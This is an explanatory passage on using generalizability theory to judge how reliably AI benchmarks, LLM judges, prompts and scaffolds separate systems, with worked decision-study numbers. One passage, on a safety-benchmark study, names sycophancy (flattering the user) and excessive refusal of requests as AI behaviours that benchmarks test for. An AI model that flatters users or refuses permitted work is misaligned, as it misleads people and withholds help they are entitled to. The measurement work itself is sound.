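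With five tasks and three raters, the reliability of the students' average scores was 0.73. The decision study projected 0.82 for ten tasks and one rater, even though that design needs only ten ratings per student instead of fifteen.

The theory also covers repeated attempts. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), a National Academies report on military jobs, describes a study in which several observers would watch service members perform a set of tasks on two occasions. Doing the same task on a second occasion corresponds to a second attempt.

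The choice of object determines what counts as error. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the objects are combinations of an item and an observation, and language models and prompts are facets, so differences between models are a source of error. In a benchmark that compares models, those differences are what the evaluator wants to measure.

### Systems, tasks and attempts

For an AI benchmark, the object is usually a system, meaning a model together with its prompt and tools. If several systems each make m attempts at the same J tasks, the result of one attempt is

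Y = μ + ν_s + ν_t + ν_st + e.

Here μ is the average over all systems and tasks, ν_s is how much better the system is than average, and ν_t is how much easier the task is than average. The interaction ν_st is the part of a system's success on a particular task that neither its general ability nor the task's difficulty explains. The last term, e, is the random variation in a single attempt. The corresponding variances are σ²_s, σ²_t, σ²_st and σ²_e. For pass/fail results, σ²_e is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs of system and task.

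*Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, explains why estimating these components takes repeated attempts. With one attempt per system-task pair, an evaluator can't tell whether a system is unusually good at a task or was lucky. Separating the two was the main reason to repeat attempts in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems, with each of two prompts. The median ICC was 0.744, so unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14% compared with a single run. Two or three runs were enough to estimate the components.

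The error in a system's average score depends on how the evaluator will use it. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, recommend relative error when the ranking matters and absolute error when the score itself matters. Relative error leaves out σ²_t, because the difficulty of shared tasks cancels when systems are compared:

relative error variance = σ²_st/J + σ²_e/(Jm)

absolute error variance = σ²_t/J + σ²_st/J + σ²_e/(Jm).

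The generalizability coefficient, G, is σ²_s divided by the sum of σ²_s and the relative error variance. The dependability coefficient, Φ, uses the absolute error variance instead and is never higher than G.

For a single system, differences between tasks combine σ²_t and σ²_st. The typical one-way ICC is therefore

ρ = (σ²_t + σ²_st) / (σ²_t + σ²_st + σ²_e),

and the absolute error variance is the variance from which Kish's design effect comes. A high ρ makes the tasks easy to tell apart. It doesn't make the systems easy to tell apart, since σ²_s appears nowhere in it.

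### A decision study with numbers

Suppose a generalizability study gives σ²_s = 0.01, σ²_t = 0.10, σ²_st = 0.05 and σ²_e = 0.09. The systems' true success rates then have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The one-way ICC is 0.15/0.24 = 0.625, which is typical of published values for agents.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts per system | Relative standard error | Absolute standard error | G | Φ |
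|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 5.8 points | 9.2 points | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.1 points | 8.7 points | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 5.0 points | 8.7 points | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.7 points | 4.9 points | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 points | 4.0 points | 0.94 | 0.86 |

One attempt at each of 100 tasks separates the systems better than 500 attempts at each of 20 tasks. With a thousand attempts per system, two systems' scores have to differ by about 14 points on 20 tasks, or about 7 points on 100 tasks, to be statistically distinguishable.

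Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about tasks and attempts, although they describe a high ICC as good reliability. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the chance variance within tasks, so ρ is about 0.83. They calculate that spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68%.

If the claim concerns only the 20 tasks in the test, a system's special strengths on those tasks are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The term σ²_st/J then counts as signal instead of error, which raises G from 0.79 to 0.99 with 50 attempts per task. Brennan gives formulas for such fixed facets but considers random ones almost always preferable. For AI benchmarks, the evaluator again has to choose between a claim about these specific tasks and a claim about the population of tasks.

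### What a one-way ICC leaves out

An evaluator who knows only the ICC cannot tell how well a benchmark compares systems. In the example, σ²_t and σ²_st add up to 0.15, and the ICC is 0.625 however that sum is divided between them. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, the standard error of the difference between two systems' scores would be 3.4 points if σ²_st were 0.01 and 10.1 points if it were 0.10.

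Prompts, judges and scaffolds add further variance components. For this reason, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, replaces a single ICC with a generalizability analysis, which is meant to show whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. However, the reported components come from a statistical model that treats each combination of language model and prompt as a single effect, so they can't separate variation between language models from variation between prompts.

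**Judges.** When a language model scores the answers, it may favour some systems over others in a way that another judge would not. Let σ²_sk be the variance of this interaction between systems and judges, and K the number of judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that it adds σ²_sk/K to the relative error variance, which doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows. With one judge and unlimited tasks, G approaches

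σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sk).

Anand estimated this limit from about 350,000 judgments on four sets of questions. For the three public sets, nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Every judge scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

For MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions, the limit was 0.60. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. Without those three, the limit rose to 0.798, just below the conventional target of 0.8, so a single judge could never reach the target. Five judges could reach it with 30 questions.

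The scoring method mattered even more than the number of judges. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so this method requires showing each pair in both orders.

Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench that published papers had claimed. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference one judge could reliably detect even with the benchmark's full 80 questions. That threshold assumes the judge was drawn at random from a set of possible judges. A paper that claims only that one particular judge prefers its system can treat the judge as fixed, which lowers the threshold, but few readers care about one judge's preferences.

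Repeated scoring also revealed that a server passing requests to the judges had initially returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The same fault would produce an ICC of 1 in an evaluation with repeated attempts.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges classify 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every response eight times for each combination of five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

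The interaction between responses and judges accounted for 43.9% of the variance. The judges disagreed more about which responses were safe than about how many were safe. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

In Messing's decision study, using three judges and three versions of the instructions, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design, with all five versions and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as one judge and one version, and reduced the error by only another 3%.

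The components' shares depend on the statistical scale. About 94% of the classifications were "safe", and the interaction's share rose from 44% to 87% in a logistic model of the same data. The order of the components stayed the same, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the shares apply to a test with a different success rate.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with known answers, so it needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance, and differences between prompts for 0.5%. Asking each question three times wasted two thirds of the calls. Using the same budget for more questions, then for more prompts once the questions ran out, halved the error.

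### The trouble with few systems

Estimating how much systems differ requires many systems, however many attempts each one makes. With only five systems, the estimated variance between systems would be very uncertain even if their scores contained no error. If the systems' true scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for that variance would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 42 systems, it would run from 0.68 to 1.6 times the estimate.

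*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how little a large number of evaluations helps. It covers 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, which test for bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and excessive refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Because one combination of model and benchmark was missing, the main generalizability analysis used only five models.

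G was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and using the data before exclusions lowered it to zero. A method that could include the sixth model gave 0.37. Gringras concludes that the data don't support using a single combined safety score to decide whether to release a model.

The estimate could be low even if the separate scores are precise, because the interaction between models and benchmarks made up 58.8% of the variance. The ranking of the models depended heavily on which kind of safety the benchmark tested, and more attempts would only measure those different rankings more precisely. The decision study projected a G of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks.

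The average effect of scaffolds was small, at 0.5% of the variance in individual outcomes, but some scaffolds affected models very differently. One scaffold splits a question into parts and combines the answers. On the sycophancy benchmark, it lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points. An evaluator who tests each model with only one scaffold can't detect these differences.

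Coefficients also depend on which systems the evaluator includes. In the worked example, suppose the systems' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, with the other components unchanged. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, G would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, although each score would be as precise as before. Similarly, when Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, compared with 4.5% for all 42 systems.

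For these reasons, Anand reports the smallest detectable difference between two systems as the main result. It doesn't depend on σ²_s, and its 95% interval extended about 7% above and below the estimate, whereas the uncertainty in σ²_s was larger than the estimate of σ²_s.

### Why reliability gives no upper bound

Repeatable scores can still be wrong. Using a set of news summaries that experts had also rated, Anand went from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges. Reliability (G) rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges identified the experts' top three systems in at most 32% of cases, compared with 19% by chance.

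Reliability can also vary between systems on the same benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark with high overall reliability can be unreliable for the strongest models, because they solve nearly every task and the tasks no longer separate them. It can also be unreliable for the weakest models, because a model that fails every task may be close to solving the easiest one or far from it.

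Suppose that ten systems each attempt the example evaluation's 20 tasks 50 times per task. Nine have success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and the tenth fails all thousand attempts. If σ²_st and σ²_e are the same as in the decision study, G is about 0.97, so the benchmark ranks these systems very reliably. With no assumption about ρ, the upper bound on the tenth system's success rate across the population of tasks is still 13.9%. If the other nine had also failed every attempt, G would be undefined (zero divided by zero), and the tenth system's bound would be the same.
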